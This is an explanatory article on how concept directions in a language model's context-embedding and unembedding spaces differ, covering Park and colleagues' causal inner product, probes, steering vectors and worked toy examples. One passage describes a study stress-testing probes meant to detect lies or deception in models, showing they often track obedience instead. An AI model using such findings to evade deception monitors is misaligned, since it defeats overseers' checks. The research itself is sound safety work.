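# Embedding and Unembedding Directions for the Same Concept in Language Models

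## What are the embedding and unembedding spaces of a language model?

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every word that might come next. It computes these probabilities using vectors, which are long lists of numbers, and some of these vectors correspond to meanings. In a well-known example from 2013, the vector from "king" to "queen" is roughly the same as the vector from "man" to "woman", as if one direction represented the difference between male and female. The linear representation hypothesis is the conjecture that high-level concepts in general correspond to directions, and much current research on the internals of language models relies on it. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, counted 11 new papers using the phrase in 2023 and 447 in 2025.

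We could use a gender direction to predict whether a model is about to write about a woman, by measuring how far its internal vector points along that direction. We could also push the vector along the direction to try to change what the model writes. But a model contains several sets of vectors, and the gender direction in one set is not necessarily the gender direction in another. The easiest way to see where these sets come from is to follow one token through the model.

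### From a token to a prediction

Given a context such as "He is the", the model first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Each token has its own row in the token embedding table, and that row is the vector that enters the first layer. These tables are large. Domyn Edge, a fairly small model from October 2026 listed in Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery*, has a vocabulary of 115,272 tokens and vectors 2,560 numbers long, so its table holds about 295 million numbers.

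From there the vector travels up through the layers of a transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models. Each layer reads the vector, computes something, and adds the result back in. If h is the vector at layer ℓ and F is what the layer computes, then

h(ℓ+1) = h(ℓ) + F(h(ℓ)).

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) popularised the name *residual stream* for this running sum. Layers use the stream to pass information to later layers, but the stream itself does no processing. Some layers also copy information between positions in the text, so by the last layer the vector at "the" can contain the information that the sentence began with "He".

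After the last layer, a normalisation step brings the vector to a standard scale. The result is the context embedding λ(x), where x is the whole context. Some papers define λ more loosely as the output of the last layer, but the formula below is exact only for the normalised vector, because the output table multiplies that vector.

The output table, or unembedding table, holds one vector γ(y) for each token y. The model scores a token by the dot product λ(x)·γ(y): multiply the two vectors entry by entry and add up. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

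P(y | x) = exp(λ(x)·γ(y)) / Σ exp(λ(x)·γ(y′)), with the sum running over every token y′.

Since the denominator is the same for every candidate, papers usually write P(y | x) ∝ exp(λ(x)·γ(y)). Adding the same vector to every γ multiplies every exponential by the same factor, which cancels. The predictions therefore depend only on differences between unembedding vectors.

Several recent models have a more complicated structure between the embedding and the unembedding. Raschka's *Recent Developments in LLM Architectures* describes how DeepSeek V4 carries four parallel residual streams and how the small Gemma 4 models feed an extra token-specific vector into every layer. In GLM-5.4, from November 2026, layers 27 to 54 run twice, so "the vector at layer 40" could mean the vector from either pass. The softmax rule applies only to the last step, so it does not depend on how the layers computed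 λ.

### Three places that people call "embedding"

The model described above has three sets of vectors in which one could look for a concept, and their names are confusing. In the literature on concept directions, "embedding space" usually means the space of the final context vectors λ, not the token embedding table, which most programmers would think of first.

This usage comes from Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), who call the λ vectors embeddings and the γ vectors unembeddings in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*. Some later papers add qualifiers. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026), for example, uses the clearer terms "context embedding space" and "token unembedding space". Elhage and colleagues noted that people also call the residual stream vectors at any layer "the embedding". The most confusing term is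 "output embedding". Press and Wolf (2016) use it for the output table in *Using the Output Embedding to Improve Language Models*, whereas Nguyen and Leng (2025), in *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, use it in defining λ, the vector on the other side of the dot product.

| Vectors | One for each | Other names in use |
|---|---|---|
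| Token embedding table | token in the vocabulary | input embedding, W_E |
| Context embeddings, λ | context the model reads | embedding, output embedding, final hidden state |
| Unembedding table, γ | token in the vocabulary | output embedding, W_U |

The word "unembedding" is also misleading, since it suggests that the output table undoes what the input table did. Elhage and colleagues consider a model with no layers, in which a token's input vector goes straight to the output table. The best such a model can do is learn which tokens tend to follow which. Its input vector for "Barack" should therefore have a large dot product with the output vector for "Obama", and need not resemble the output vector for "Barack". Lopardo, Harish and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space*, found almost no resemblance on average between a token's input and output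 rows in two full-sized models that keep separate tables. The average cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles, was 0.012 in a one-billion-parameter OLMo model and −0.001 in Pythia-2.8B.

Developers can also make the two tables identical by using a single matrix both to look up input tokens and to score output tokens. This is called *weight tying*. Press and Wolf recommended it for the recurrent networks of their day, and part of its appeal is that it makes the model smaller. The two tables make up 73.4% of the parameters in the smallest Pythia model, which has 70 million, according to Lopardo and colleagues, but only about 9% in the 2.8-billion-parameter version. Smaller models therefore often tie the tables, while larger ones mostly do not. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) lists Llama-3.2 and Gemma-3 as tied, and DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3-32B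 and OLMo-2 as untied.

A tied model uses the same table for its input and output token vectors, and these are the "embeddings" and "unembeddings" that it shares. The context vectors λ are separate from this table, and the layers compute them anew for each text. Tying therefore doesn't imply that the model has only one gender direction. Whether it affects how directions among the context vectors relate to the output table is an empirical question.

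### Reading a concept from the output

The output table has one property that makes it an attractive place to start. Write down the probabilities of two words, y1 and y0, in the same context and take the logarithm of their ratio. The denominators cancel, leaving

log [P(y1 | x) / P(y0 | x)] = λ(x)·γ(y1) − λ(x)·γ(y0) = λ(x)·(γ(y1) − γ(y0)).

The left side is the log-odds of one word against the other. So the difference γ("queen") − γ("king") is a vector whose dot product with the context embedding gives exactly how strongly the model favours "queen" over "king". Nobody has to train anything to get it. (A few models break the rule slightly. One 501-billion-parameter model in Raschka's gallery caps its scores at 30 before the softmax, and the cap bends the straight line for large scores.)

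For example, suppose vectors have only two entries and the vocabulary has only three words, with γ("king") = (2, 0.5), γ("queen") = (1, 2) and γ("ruler") = (0, 3). If the context embedding is λ = (1, 2), the scores are 3, 5 and 6, and the probabilities are 3.5%, 26% and 70.5%. The difference γ("queen") − γ("king") is (−1, 1.5), and its dot product with λ is 2, so "queen" is e² ≈ 7.4 times as likely as "king". The word "ruler" has most of the probability but doesn't affect that ratio.

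"King" and "queen" are a counterfactual pair, two words that differ only in the concept of interest. If the vector differences for many such pairs ("man" and "woman", "father" and "mother") all point roughly the same way, their common direction is a *concept direction* for gender. The softmax rule does not guarantee that they point the same way, so whether they do is an empirical question.

A more common way to read a concept is to train a *probe*. A researcher collects internal vectors from texts with and without the concept and fits a linear function that predicts which is which, typically

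P(concept present) = σ(β·λ + b),

where σ squashes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The fitted vector β is then a direction for the concept, and the formula has the same shape as the one for two words, with a learned β in place of the difference of two γ's and an added constant b. The learned version needs more caution. A probe can score well by memorising which words carry which label, as *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) points out, and even an honest success shows only that the information is present in the vector. It leaves open whether the model uses that information when it writes. Lee and colleagues treat these as two separate claims, one about how a representation forms and one about what the later computation does with it, and complain that the literature often runs them together.

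### Changing a concept

We can test directly whether the model uses a direction by intervening on its internal state. A *steering vector* is a vector added to that state to change the model's behaviour. The gender direction from the output table is the obvious one to try.

In the toy model, adding (−1, 1.5) to λ gives (0, 3.5). The log-odds of "queen" over "king" rise from 2 to 5.25, which makes "queen" about 190 times as likely as "king". But the score of "ruler" rises even more, from 6 to 10.5, so "ruler" has 97% of the probability and "queen" falls from 26% to 3%.

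This example is contrived, with "ruler" placed where it would do the most damage, and real models have thousands of dimensions, which can keep words from interfering with one another. But it shows that a direction can be perfect for reading a concept and still be a poor one to add. *The Information Geometry of Softmax* (Park, Nief et al., 2026) describes this addition as a type mismatch. Similarly, a list of prices and a list of quantities can have the same number of entries, and multiplying them entry by entry and summing gives a total cost, but adding a price to a quantity is meaningless. The vectors γ and λ also have the same number of entries, but the model combines them only through a product.

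Researchers mostly measure how much a push changes the predictions as a whole with the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, or KL divergence. For distributions P and Q, it is the sum over all words of P(y) log [P(y)/Q(y)]. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as Q gives too little probability to words that are likely under P. The result depends on the order of the distributions. In the toy model, the divergence is 0.53 from the old prediction to the new one and 0.24 from the new one to the old. The KL divergence counts every change, including the one the experimenter wanted, so it can't by itself separate the intended shift from off-target change.

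Comparing concept directions with each other requires an *inner product*, a rule that takes two vectors from the same space and returns a number. The inner product determines lengths and angles, including whether the direction for male versus female is at right angles to the one for English versus French. The ordinary dot product u·v is an inner product, and so is uᵀMv for any symmetric matrix M that gives every nonzero vector a positive length. The softmax rule only multiplies a λ by a γ, so it doesn't determine which M to use between two γ's. Park and colleagues made that choice a central question of their 2023 paper.

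One candidate inner product comes from the *covariance* matrix of the unembedding vectors, which records how much each entry varies across the vocabulary and which entries rise and fall together. This inner product can correct for the uneven variation. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) describes an equivalent method, which is to *whiten* the vectors, or rescale them so that their covariance becomes the identity matrix, and then take ordinary dot products.

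### The layers in between

The exact results so far hold at the network's last layer. Lee and colleagues stress that the main theoretical results on concept directions apply only to that layer, while experiments tend to find the clearest effects in other layers. In one study they cite, of traits such as sycophancy and truthfulness in a 28-layer model, probing and steering both worked best at layer 15. So anyone who wants to use an output-derived direction in practice has to ask what it means in the middle layers.

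The simplest way to interpret the residual stream at a middle layer is to treat it as if it came from the last layer. The *logit lens*, which the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, does this by applying the final normalisation and the unembedding table, and takes the result as the model's provisional prediction. In GPT-2, these predictions converge fairly steadily on the final one. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) found that the lens works less well in other models. In more than half the layers of BLOOM and the smallest OPT model, it often just returned the input token. In GPT-Neo-2.7B it gives sensible predictions in the late layers, but at most depths its average word frequencies differed from those of the final output by 4 to 5 bits of KL divergence. By comparison, the final outputs of a small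 and a large Pythia model differed by 0.0068 bits on the same measure.

*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* proposes that the same information is represented in different directions at different layers. To correct for this, the *tuned lens* learns a matrix A and an offset b for each layer, then applies the logit lens to Ah + b instead of the hidden vector h. Training adjusts A and b to minimise the KL divergence between the lens's prediction and the model's final one. This makes the lens better at predicting the output, but it does not necessarily show what the later layers do with h.

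A newer tool, the Jacobian lens, estimates how a small change at a given layer affects the last layer, averages that effect over many prompts, and combines the result with the unembedding matrix. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) uses it to get one direction per vocabulary token at a middle layer. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) notes that the logit lens is the special case in which the change reaches the last layer unaltered.

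Suppose someone averages γ("queen") − γ("king"), γ("woman") − γ("man") and a few dozen more such differences, and calls the result the gender direction. They can use it to read gender from the final context vector, to the extent that the pairs agree. The softmax rule does not establish whether they can also steer with it there without unwanted effects on other words, or whether either use still works at layer 15.

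## Why does one concept have two different directions?

Adding the averaged gender direction to a context vector can change more than gender. Park and colleagues (2023) therefore defined two directions for every concept, one in the embedding space and one in the unembedding space, and proved what each does. A four-word vocabulary is enough to show how the two differ.

### What counts as a concept

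Park and colleagues treat a concept as any factor in the output that can change while the rest stays the same. For example, a model can change "king" to "queen" without switching language, or to "roi" without changing the monarch's sex. Formally, a concept is a hidden variable W that depends on the context and influences the next word. They consider only concepts with two values and put the values in order, as in male⇒female, so that the sign of a direction has a meaning. The direction for female⇒male is the opposite of the one for male⇒female.

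Y(0) and Y(1) are the two members of a counterfactual pair, such as "king" and "queen" for male⇒female. Two concepts are *causally separable* if every combination of their values is possible. Male⇒female and English⇒French are separable because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" all exist. English⇒French and English⇒Russian are not, because they cannot vary independently. A possible combination counts even if it is rare, so male⇒female and English⇒French would still be separable in a library where nearly all the French books were about men.

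### The direction that reads a concept

A concept W has an *unembedding direction* γ_W if, for every counterfactual pair, the difference γ(Y(1)) − γ(Y(0)) is a positive multiple of γ_W. The differences can vary in length but must all point the same way.

The first theorem follows from the log-odds formula for two words. For any context embedding λ, the log-odds of Y(1) against Y(0) are

λ·(γ(Y(1)) − γ(Y(0))) = α λ·γ_W,

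where α is the positive multiple that belongs to this pair. So a single vector reads gender for every pair, up to a scale that may differ between "king" and "queen" on the one hand and "actor" and "actress" on the other. (The paper's prose describes this as the probability of "king", but with the order male⇒female the formula gives "queen".)

Now take a vocabulary of four words with

γ("king") = (0, 0), γ("queen") = (1, 0), γ("roi") = (1, 1), γ("reine") = (2, 1).

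"Queen" minus "king" is (1, 0), and so is "reine" minus "roi", so the unembedding direction for gender is (1, 0). Both French words differ from their English counterparts by (1, 1), which is the unembedding direction for language. In a context with λ = (a, b), the log-odds of female against male are a, and the log-odds of French against English are a + b.

The vectors for "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" form a parallelogram, as they must whenever gender and language both have exact directions that aren't parallel. The routes from "king" to "reine" through "queen" and through "roi" end at the same point only if opposite sides are equal. Park and colleagues say the scale α might differ between "king"/"queen" and "roi"/"reine", but that can happen only if the language direction is inexact.

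### The direction that changes it

The second definition starts from contexts instead of words. Consider "He is the monarch of England," and "She is the monarch of England,", with embeddings λ0 and λ1. The pair qualifies if it meets two conditions. First, the concept must become more likely: P(W=1 | λ1) > P(W=1 | λ0). Second, for every concept Z that is causally separable from W,

P(W, Z | λ1) / P(W, Z | λ0) = P(W | λ1) / P(W | λ0).

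Since P(W, Z) = P(W) P(Z | W), the second condition requires P(Z | W) to be the same in both contexts. French words must make up the same share of the female words' total probability in both contexts, and likewise for the male words. If λ1 − λ0 is a positive multiple of the same vector λ_W for every qualifying pair, then λ_W is the *embedding direction* of the concept.

*The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* restates these conditions as "attribute activation" and "causal selectivity", but its second condition differs slightly because it holds the overall probability of Z constant. If the likely French words in some context were mostly female, a push towards female words could make French more likely overall without changing the share of French within each gender.

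Park and colleagues next prove a lemma that connects the two directions:

λ_W·γ_W > 0, and λ_W·γ_Z = 0 for every separable concept Z.

By the first theorem, moving from λ0 to λ1 changes the log-odds of W within a pair by α(λ1 − λ0)·γ_W, which is positive by the first condition. With W held fixed, the same move changes the log-odds of Z by another positive multiple of (λ1 − λ0)·γ_Z, which is zero by the second condition. The lemma follows because λ1 − λ0 points along λ_W.

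Steering by adding cλ_W to any context embedding changes the log-odds of W by αc λ_W·γ_W, which grows in proportion to c. It changes the log-odds of Z by αc λ_W·γ_Z, which is zero. Steering therefore makes "queen" more likely relative to "king" without changing the odds of "roi" relative to "king".

In the four-word example, the gender embedding direction must have a positive dot product with (1, 0) and a zero dot product with (1, 1). Only (1, −1) and its positive multiples meet both requirements. The table compares (1, −1) with the unembedding direction, starting from λ = (0, −2), a context that strongly favours English and favours neither gender.

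| | king | queen | roi | reine | All female words | All French words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before, λ = (0, −2) | 44.0% | 44.0% | 6.0% | 6.0% | 50.0% | 11.9% |
| After adding (1, 0) | 19.7% | 53.4% | 7.2% | 19.7% | 73.1% | 26.9% |
| After adding (1, −1) | 23.7% | 64.4% | 3.2% | 8.7% | 73.1% | 11.9% |

Both pushes have the same effect on gender. But adding the unembedding direction also more than doubles the probability of French, because the push also raises the score of "roi", which has a larger first entry than "king".

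The theorem covers only comparisons within such sets of words, so it gives no guarantee about a word like "ruler", which belongs to no gender pair. Park and colleagues later pointed out in *The Information Geometry of Softmax* that constant differences between scores do not imply constant probabilities.

### A measurement and a displacement

The unembedding direction measures a context vector by assigning it a number, while the embedding direction is a displacement from one context vector to another.

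We can picture the context vectors as points on a map, with contour lines along which the gender log-odds are constant. To make the output more female, we have to cross these lines, but if we consider only gender, we have no reason to prefer one angle over another. To also keep the language the same, we have to move along a contour of the language measurement, which in the example runs in the direction (1, −1).

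So the direction for reading gender depends only on the gender words, but the direction for changing it also depends on every other concept we want to leave alone. If the French words had been at (0, 1) and (1, 1), the language direction would have been (0, 1), and we could have used (1, 0) both to read gender and to change it. More generally, the two directions agree whenever a concept's unembedding direction is at right angles, in the ordinary sense, to those of all separable concepts.

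Using the gender displacement (1, −1) to read gender also gives wrong results. In the example, the embedding direction for language is (0, 1), which raises the French words and leaves gender unchanged. Each switch to French adds (0, 1) to the context vector and so lowers the gender reading by 1, making French contexts look more male than they are. With the correct reading vector, (1, 0), the reading stays the same after the switch.

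*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) makes the same distinction for activations inside networks. It calls the direction along which an activation moves when a concept changes the *pattern*, and the vector that best predicts the concept from the activation the *filter*. The filter points in a different direction from the pattern because it has to cancel whatever else moves the activation, and the two coincide only if activations vary equally in all directions. To erase a concept, projecting out the pattern removes all the linearly readable information about it, while projecting out the filter disables one detector but leaves information that another linear detector can recover. The parallel with Park and colleagues' definitions is close but inexact, since a filter depends on the activations in a particular dataset and γ_W depends only on the output table.

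### How a trained probe differs

According to Park and colleagues, a probe may not recover the unembedding direction, even though it is also a measurement, because it can learn correlations in its training data. If the French texts in that data are mostly about men, a probe for gender can learn to treat French as evidence of maleness. Differences such as γ("queen") − γ("king") are computed without any texts, so they cannot pick up that correlation. The 2023 paper therefore suggests that the unembedding direction might be an ideal probe.

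Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, proved that a gender probe can use language even when the gender signal is strong enough on its own. Suppose each context vector has one entry for gender and one for language, and the training set contains four contexts: female English at (2, −1), female French at (4, 1), male English at (−4, −1) and male French at (−2, 1). The gender entry alone classifies all four correctly, and language does not correlate with gender. But training typically tends to produce the boundary with the largest margin, meaning the greatest distance to the nearest examples. A probe along (1, 0) has a margin of 2. Tilting it to (2, −1) increases the margin to about 2.24, so the trained probe gives language half as much weight as gender.

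The tilt moves the two examples nearest the boundary further from it because they happen to be female English and male French. Kumar and colleagues argue more generally that if a correlated feature separates the hardest examples, a small tilt towards that feature moves them away from the boundary, while the easier examples are far enough away to stay on the correct side. Balanced labels and perfect accuracy therefore don't guarantee that a direction represents only the intended concept.

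Recent experiments have found such contamination. *Probing the Probes* (2025) reports that accurate classifier probes often rely heavily on features that predict a concept without being necessary to it. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026), von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues examined eight existing probes for truth, lies or deception on Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B. They built three tests in which truth conflicts with something that usually accompanies it. In one, the model must add 7 and 6 and give the answer in square brackets. The true answer, "(13)", breaks the formatting rule, while the false answer, "[11]", follows it. Every probe failed at least one test, many because they tracked obedience or the likelihood of the answer. A new linear probe passed all three after training on simple facts that included answers that conflicted with instructions. The contamination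 therefore comes largely from the training data, and better data can reduce it.

Trained probes can also be poor at steering. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) restricts probes to the directions in a layer that have the greatest effect on later computation. The restricted probes detected concepts nearly as well as ordinary ones and steered better, with median improvements ranging from 17% for Llama to 118% for Gemma. They often did about as well as a simpler method, which uses the difference between the average activations with and without the concept. This result is expected from the distinction between filter and pattern, because the difference between the averages is the pattern.

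The unembedding direction also contains unrelated information. The French words "bas" and "est" are single tokens in LLaMA-2, but they also begin "basalt" and "estuary", so their vectors carry more than the French meaning. Park and colleagues acknowledge that this adds a lot of noise. They have also become more cautious about ideal probes, writing in their 2026 paper that it is unclear what makes a probe ideal or how to find one.

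### Other meanings of "linear representation"

In their survey, Lee and colleagues distinguish several claims that researchers call the linear representation hypothesis. The strong version is that every feature a network uses corresponds to a direction. It has known counterexamples, such as days of the week, which some models arrange in a circle. The weak version is that some features correspond to directions, which is almost impossible to refute because any feature that doesn't can be treated as an exception. Lee and colleagues classify Park and colleagues' account as a third, causal version. It is easier to test because Park and colleagues specify the word pairs and predict what will happen to each.

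That account contains three ideas: the differences between pairs share a direction, a linear function measures the concept, and adding a vector changes the concept (intervention). The theorems connect the shared direction to measurement for word vectors and to intervention for context vectors. Lee and colleagues add linear separability, the property that trained probes test.

They also propose a simpler way to unify these ideas that would work at any layer. If v is the direction for a feature and v·λ is its reading, then

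(λ + cv)·v = λ·v + c‖v‖²,

so adding v always raises the reading of v. This is correct, but it holds for any vector whatever, including a random one, and it says nothing about other concepts. In the four-word example, adding (1, 0) raises the gender reading by 1 just as the formula predicts, and it raises the French reading by 1 too. The embedding direction exists to prevent that side effect, and the simpler unification leaves it out.

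### Limits of the definitions

The definitions assume that the output word reveals the value of the concept, as "king" reveals male. Many concepts of practical interest, such as honesty, don't show in a single word. Others have no counterfactual partner. Lee and colleagues give the example of a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that stands for the Golden Gate Bridge. They also note that one label can cover different features, as when papers use "gender" for both the difference between "king" and "queen" and a model's tendency to assume that a nurse is a woman.

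The restriction to two values is less serious, and later work relaxes it. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, from the same group, extends the account to features without a natural contrast, such as whether the output is about an animal, and to categories with many members. *Concept Component Analysis* (2026) defines a concept as a hidden variable with any finite number of values.

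Tokenisation is a harder problem. LLaMA-2 splits "princess" into "prin" and "cess", so γ("princess") does not exist. Park and colleagues had to discard such pairs, which left 11 for gender and 4 for pronoun⇒possessive. *Frame Representation Hypothesis* (Valois, Souza and colleagues, 2024) reports that in most models single tokens make up less than 1% of the entries in a large multilingual dictionary, so it represents a word as an ordered sequence of token vectors. The order matters because Gemma 2 builds "admit" from "ad" and "mit", and the Spanish "mitad" ("half") from the same two tokens reversed. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) raises the same objection to the follow-up work on categories, which cannot place "Babe Ruth" among the baseball players.

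The embedding direction may not be unique, or may not exist at all. If there are too few separable concepts, more than one vector meets the conditions. For example, if the four words had a third entry, equal to 0 for all of them, then (1, −1, 5) and (1, −1, 0) would both change gender without changing language. If there are too many separable concepts, no vector meets all the conditions. If the two-dimensional example contained a third concept, separable from gender and with unembedding direction (1, 2), the only vector at right angles to both (1, 1) and (1, 2) would be the zero vector, which cannot change gender.

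Park and colleagues avoid both cases by assuming that, in a space of d dimensions, there are d − 1 other separable concepts whose unembedding directions form a basis together with the target's. The vectors in their LLaMA-2 model have 4,096 entries, so the assumption requires 4,095 other concepts, while they study 27 in total. Valois and colleagues start from the common view that models represent far more concepts than they have dimensions. If so, the conditions can probably hold only approximately. The embedding direction is also hard to find from contexts, because pairs of prompts that differ in only one concept are rare. Park and colleagues therefore calculate it from the word vectors, using the causal inner product.

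## How does the causal inner product convert one direction into the other?

Finding a vector at right angles to every separable concept is easy with four words but impractical in a real model. Park and colleagues instead look for a single matrix M that turns any concept's unembedding direction γ_W into its embedding direction λ_W. The simplest candidate is the identity matrix, which uses the same numbers in both spaces. It would work if separable concepts were at right angles under the ordinary dot product, but language model training doesn't guarantee that they are.

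### Why the angles are arbitrary

Take any invertible matrix A and any vector β, and replace all the vectors in a model by

g(y) = Aγ(y) + β and l(x) = A⁻ᵀλ(x),

where A⁻ᵀ is the inverse of the transpose of A. The new scores are

l(x)·g(y) = λ(x)ᵀA⁻¹(Aγ(y) + β) = λ(x)·γ(y) + λ(x)ᵀA⁻¹β.

The last term is the same for every word, so it cancels in the softmax. The predictions therefore don't change, and neither does the training loss, which depends on the vectors only through the predictions.

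The angles between directions do change. In the four-word example, the directions for gender, (1, 0), and language, (1, 1), have a cosine similarity of 0.71. The matrix A = [[1, −1], [0, 1]] leaves (1, 0) unchanged and turns (1, 1) into (0, 1), so the cosine becomes 0. The matrix [[1, −2], [0, 1]] also leaves (1, 0) unchanged but turns (1, 1) into (−1, 1), so the cosine becomes −0.71. All three descriptions are of the same model, but gender and language look similar in the first, unrelated in the second and opposed in the third.

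*Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025) shows that a model's output probabilities determine its final context vector up to a linear transformation, because the log-ratios of those probabilities are linear in that vector.

The problem is older than large language models. *Invariance and identifiability issues for word embeddings* (2019) pointed out that researchers were ranking word vectors by cosine similarities that depend on an arbitrary choice of coordinates. Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, found an extreme case in a simple recommender model, where one permitted rescaling makes the cosine between any two different items zero without changing the recommendations.

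Cain (2026), in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, tried this on trained networks by inserting a matrix after a hidden layer and the matrix's inverse into the classifier that follows. In a small network that recognises digits, every prediction stayed the same, but cosine similarities between hidden vectors changed by 0.13 on average. The overlap between each image's ten nearest neighbours before and after (neighbours on both lists divided by neighbours on either) averaged 0.72. For two lists of ten, that means about 8.4 shared neighbours, so the share of neighbours that changed is closer to 16% than to the roughly 28% Cain reports.

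A trained model ends up with one particular set of angles, and training may favour some sets over others. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019) notes that neural network training is sensitive to linear transformations, even when they don't change what a network can compute. When Steck and colleagues added regularisation that penalised the size of each set of vectors separately, much as weight decay does in deep learning, the solution became unique up to rotation, which preserves cosines. *In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (2026) argues more generally that cosines are meaningful if the training objective rules out the transformations that would change them. But a unique solution can still give the wrong cosines for comparing concepts. Steck and colleagues leave open whether theirs gives the best measure of similarity in meaning, and a penalty on large weights has no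 obvious connection with whether gender and language can vary independently.

### An inner product that respects concepts

Park and colleagues therefore choose the inner product by its effect on concepts. An inner product ⟨·,·⟩ on differences between word vectors is a *causal inner product* if

⟨γ_W, γ_Z⟩ = 0 for every pair of causally separable concepts W and Z.

The causal inner product is defined so that the directions for gender and language are at right angles. *What (and Why) is a Linear Representation?*, a talk about this theory, presents this as a requirement that the researchers imposed and that the ordinary dot product generally fails to meet.

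Any inner product can be written as ⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀMv, where M is a symmetric matrix. If we fix the first vector as γ_W, the inner product assigns each word difference v the number (Mγ_W)·v. A context embedding λ also assigns each word difference a number, λ·v, which is the log-odds of one word against the other. The inner product therefore converts γ_W into the context vector Mγ_W. This conversion, called the *Riesz isomorphism*, pairs each vector in one space with exactly one vector in the other.

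Every inner product supplies such a dictionary, including the ordinary one, where M is the identity. The unification theorem says that a causal inner product supplies the right translation for concepts:

Mγ_W = λ_W, up to a positive scale.

The proof uses the dot products of Mγ_W with the unembedding directions. Its dot product with γ_W is ⟨γ_W, γ_W⟩, which is positive for any inner product. Its dot product with γ_Z, for any separable concept Z, is ⟨γ_W, γ_Z⟩, which is zero by the definition of the causal inner product. An embedding direction has to meet these two conditions. Under the basis assumption, only one direction meets both, so Mγ_W must be the embedding direction.

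### Finding the matrix

The theorem doesn't give a method for finding M, so Park and colleagues make an assumption about the vocabulary. The alternative is to collect concepts and solve for a matrix that puts every separable pair at right angles, which they consider infeasible. For LLaMA-2, this symmetric 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has about 8.4 million independent entries.

The assumption is that λ_W·γ and λ_Z·γ are independent for separable concepts W and Z when γ is the vector of a word drawn uniformly at random from the vocabulary. For example, knowing that the word is French helps little in guessing whether it refers to a man or a woman. The proof needs only that the two products are uncorrelated. It also needs d mutually separable concepts whose directions form a basis. The proof then takes three steps.

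1. Scale the d unembedding directions to length 1 under the causal inner product and make them the columns of a matrix G. Since they are also at right angles under that inner product, GᵀMG = I, and therefore M⁻¹ = GGᵀ.
2. By the unification theorem, the embedding directions are the columns of MG. Since their readings are uncorrelated across the vocabulary, (MG)ᵀCov(γ)(MG) is a diagonal matrix. Call it D⁻¹.
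3. Step 1 gives MG = G⁻ᵀ. Substituting this into step 2 gives Cov(γ) = GD⁻¹Gᵀ, or equivalently GᵀCov(γ)⁻¹G = D.

The diagonal matrix D remains unknown. Right angles among d concepts impose d(d − 1)/2 constraints, while a symmetric matrix has d(d + 1)/2 free entries, so d numbers are left over. Park and colleagues say that they have no principle for choosing them. They set D to the identity, which turns step 3 into Cov(γ) = GGᵀ = M⁻¹, so that

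M = Cov(γ)⁻¹ and λ_W = Cov(γ)⁻¹γ_W.

The recipe is to average the differences between counterfactual word pairs, compute the covariance of the whole unembedding table, and multiply the average by the inverse of that covariance. It needs no prompts or further training.

For the four words, with γ("king") = (0, 0), γ("queen") = (1, 0), γ("roi") = (1, 1) and γ("reine") = (2, 1), the covariance and its inverse are

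Cov(γ) = [[0.5, 0.25], [0.25, 0.25]] and Cov(γ)⁻¹ = 4·[[1, −1], [−1, 2]].

Multiplying the gender direction (1, 0) by the inverse gives (4, −4), and multiplying the language direction (1, 1) gives (0, 4). These point along the correct embedding directions, (1, −1) and (0, 1).

The recipe also solves the problem of arbitrary coordinates. If we replace γ by Aγ + β, the covariance becomes A Cov(γ) Aᵀ, and the recipe gives A⁻ᵀCov(γ)⁻¹γ_W. This is the old answer multiplied by A⁻ᵀ, which is also how context vectors transform, so the push has the same effect on the predictions in every coordinate system. If we add γ_W itself, the side effects depend on which of the equivalent coordinate systems training happened to produce.

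Converting with Cov(γ)⁻¹ has another justification, which doesn't rely on separable concepts. Among all pushes δ that raise the gender log-odds by a given amount, the one along Cov(γ)⁻¹γ_W gives the score changes the smallest variance across the vocabulary. In the example, (1, 0) and (1, −1) both raise the gender log-odds by 1. The first changes the four scores by 0, 1, 1 and 2, a variance of 0.5. The second changes them by 0, 1, 0 and 1, a variance of 0.25, which is the smallest possible for a push that raises the gender log-odds by 1.

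### Whitening

We can also apply the inner product once to all the vectors and then work with ordinary dot products. Choose A = M^(1/2), the symmetric matrix whose square is M. Word vectors are then multiplied by M^(1/2) and context vectors by M^(−1/2), which leaves the predictions unchanged. The embedding direction becomes

M^(−1/2)λ_W = M^(−1/2)Mγ_W = M^(1/2)γ_W,

which is the transformed unembedding direction. With M = Cov(γ)⁻¹, this transformation whitens the word vectors. The table shows its effect on the four-word example.

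| | Unembedding direction | Embedding direction |
|---|---|---|
| Gender, original | (1, 0) | (4, −4) |
| Language, original | (1, 1) | (0, 4) |
| Gender, whitened | (1.79, −0.89) | (1.79, −0.89) |
| Language, whitened | (0.89, 1.79) | (0.89, 1.79) |

The parallelogram formed by the four words has become a square with sides of length 2.

The last two columns would agree even if the theory were false. If we compute λ_W as Mγ_W, the two directions coincide after the transformation for any positive definite M, even one chosen at random. The theory's empirical claim is that the vector computed with this particular M does not change separable concepts.

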